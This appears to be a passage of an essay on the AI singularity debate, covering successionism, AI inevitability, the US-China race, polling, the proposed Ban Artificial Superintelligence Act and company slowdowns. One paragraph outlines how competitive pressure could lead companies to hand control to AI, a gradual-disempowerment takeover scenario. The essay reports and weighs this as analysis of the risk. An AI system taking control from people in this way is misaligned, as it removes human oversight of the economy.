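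An obvious objection is that the label groups bitter opponents together. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop AI development, while Andreessen's manifesto lists "existential risk" among the enemy's ideas. Torres answers that both camps still expect the future to be digital. That similarity is real, but people who want opposite laws are not one political movement. An idea's roots in eugenics also can't show that it is wrong today. The advice about testing is sound whether or not one accepts the label.

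A small group of "successionists" welcome the replacement of humans, arguing that a sufficiently impressive AI would be humanity's rightful heir. This is posthumanism in the strong sense. Musk's position is less clear. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces his October 2026 post calling the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". According to *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (Інше ТВ, 2026), a Ukrainian account of Sanders's essay in *The Atlantic*, Sanders took this to mean that Musk sees humanity as only a stepping stone. That is a natural reading of the metaphor, although Musk did not say that people should disappear.

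OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture that gives its author's views and not the company's, describes how AI could replace people without anyone wanting it. If a company's AI systems could do its research, negotiate its contracts and run its factories better than people can, even people who use AI, human managers would only slow the company down. Its owners would then have a strong reason to hand control to the AI. If companies everywhere did the same, people would lose control of the economy through ordinary competition. This is more worrying than a plot by billionaires, because it doesn't require any plotters, and exposing them would not stop it.

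### Destiny or choice?

Kurzweil has called the Singularity humanity's "destiny", and Fisher and Severini quote a 2021 essay in which Altman described the coming technological future as "unstoppable". The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We’re Not Ready For* (2026) observes that people who promote merging describe it both as a contest that humans must win and as a fate they can't avoid. These descriptions seem to contradict each other.

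Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped develop virtual reality, has objected to such talk since *One Half a Manifesto* (2000). He thinks engineers who treat machines as the next stage of evolution present a belief as a technical fact, and so avoid responsibility for what they choose to build. In *There Is No A.I.* (2023), he describes AI as a tool for combining the work of the many people whose writing and pictures went into it. He argues that calling it a creature hides those people and the companies' decisions. He wants companies to identify and pay the contributors. Hawley made a related proposal in 2025, calling for property rights in personal data.

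AI systems now produce proofs nobody fully understands, which makes them harder to describe as a mixture of other people's work than they were in 2023. Lanier's point about responsibility still holds, since people decide when to train a model and whether to release it. Andreessen's manifesto unintentionally supports this point. It calls for the deliberate acceleration of technology "to ensure the fulfillment of the Law of Accelerating Returns", which would be unnecessary if that were a law of nature.

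Some critics and builders of AI now question whether the future they describe is inevitable. Hawley called the future he fears "only one possible future". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang of Meta, in the essay where he warned that superintelligence was arriving, also urged the industry to question the assumption that it is inevitable. A more careful argument for inevitability is that any one company can stop, but its decision may change little if its rivals carry on.

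### Would China stop too?

Defenders of the AI race also argue that if the United States paused, China would go ahead. Sanders wants Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI, as Ronald Reagan negotiated nuclear arms agreements with Mikhail Gorbachev. Bannon would rather cut China off from advanced chips, American capital and jobs in American AI laboratories.

The argument for racing to build a superintelligence depends on whether the winner could control it. If the winner could, coming second might be a disaster. If nobody could, neither country would gain by building it first, and both would have a reason to agree to stop. They would still need to detect cheating. Inspectors can count large data centres, much as they counted missiles, but they have no similar way to track ideas for better software. A treaty would therefore be much easier to enforce if AI progress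 requires ever more chips, as one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates suggests, than if researchers can keep advancing with the chips they already have.

### What voters and governments have done

Sanders's essay cites polls in which 91 per cent of Americans say AI needs safeguards, 74 per cent distrust the heads of AI companies and 73 per cent worry that AI could threaten human survival. Such figures depend heavily on how the question is worded, since "safeguards" could mean anything from a warning label to a ban.

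People also express caution when asked more specific questions. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, 64 per cent said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development with little regulation. The institute campaigns for a ban, and the 64 per cent includes both people who would accept superhuman AI one day and people who never would.

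The best evidence of public opinion on merger comes from a 2021 Pew Research Center survey, which asked 10,260 American adults about brain chips that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. Of those surveyed, 13 per cent thought widespread use of the chips would be good for society, 56 per cent thought it would be bad, and 78 per cent would not want a chip themselves. But 77 per cent favoured implants that would help paralysed people move. Most respondents evidently accept brain implants but object to using them for enhancement, though they answered before chatbots became popular and may have changed their minds.

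The Future of Life Institute also organised the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people have signed it, including Bannon, Geoffrey Hinton and Prince Harry. In September 2026 Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Trump, who has dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax", said later that month that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

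Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that it would permanently ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause the most advanced development until a new federal department had set safety rules. Some violations would carry prison terms of up to 20 years. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that computers have long exceeded people at particular tasks, so regulators applying the bill's definition would have to decide how broad an advantage to allow. The bill has stayed in committee, and Sanders plans to revive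 it in January 2027.

The companies have shifted their positions a little. On 30 November Amodei called for a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself. Phillips (2026) reports in *Call Me A Radical* that Anthropic will delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve later ones. Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed "evolving limits" on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Unlike Sanders's limits, theirs would rise as safety improved.

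Legislators have done less about human-machine merger, apart from protecting brain data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information derived from it, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain recordings. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. These laws mainly govern what companies may do with signals they read from the brain, and would do little to stop a device from sending signals into it.

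### Forecasts that change their own dates

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that society may change abruptly before the technology does. He defines a *social singularity* as a break in social life caused by people expecting the technological one. Their response must be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so protest alone doesn't count. The forecast could then prove false because people believed it and acted to prevent what it predicted.

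By that standard there has been no social singularity yet, since the bill is in committee and the president opposes it. The effect of a forecast is also hard to separate from the effect of events, as with von Foerster's doomsday. The autumn's alarm followed both the break-in at Hugging Face and predictions of superintelligence.

Forecasts can also hasten what they predict. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. A company that expects a rival to reach AGI in 2028 has a reason to buy chips now, and those chips bring the date closer. Governments can respond the same way. Programmable Mutter's *What AI debates have to do with alchemy* argues that the Biden administration staked national security on the belief that AGI was close.

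Many published dates don't account for the chance that politics will slow AI development. Lifland and his colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and the AI Impacts survey asks researchers to assume that science continues undisrupted. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028 if there is no slowdown, and a 25 per cent chance of a slowdown that delays it past 2028. The overall chance by the end of 2028 is then 0.75 × 60, or 45 per cent, so the median moves past 2028 even though the forecaster's view of the technology hasn't changed.

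The measures companies have announced would move dates much less. If Anthropic otherwise needed three months to use one model to help build an improved one, a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by about 15 per cent. Six weeks is also small compared with the forecasts' margins of error, which run to years. A delay at one company slows the whole field only if others wait too. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Amazon released a new model that anyone may download and modify.
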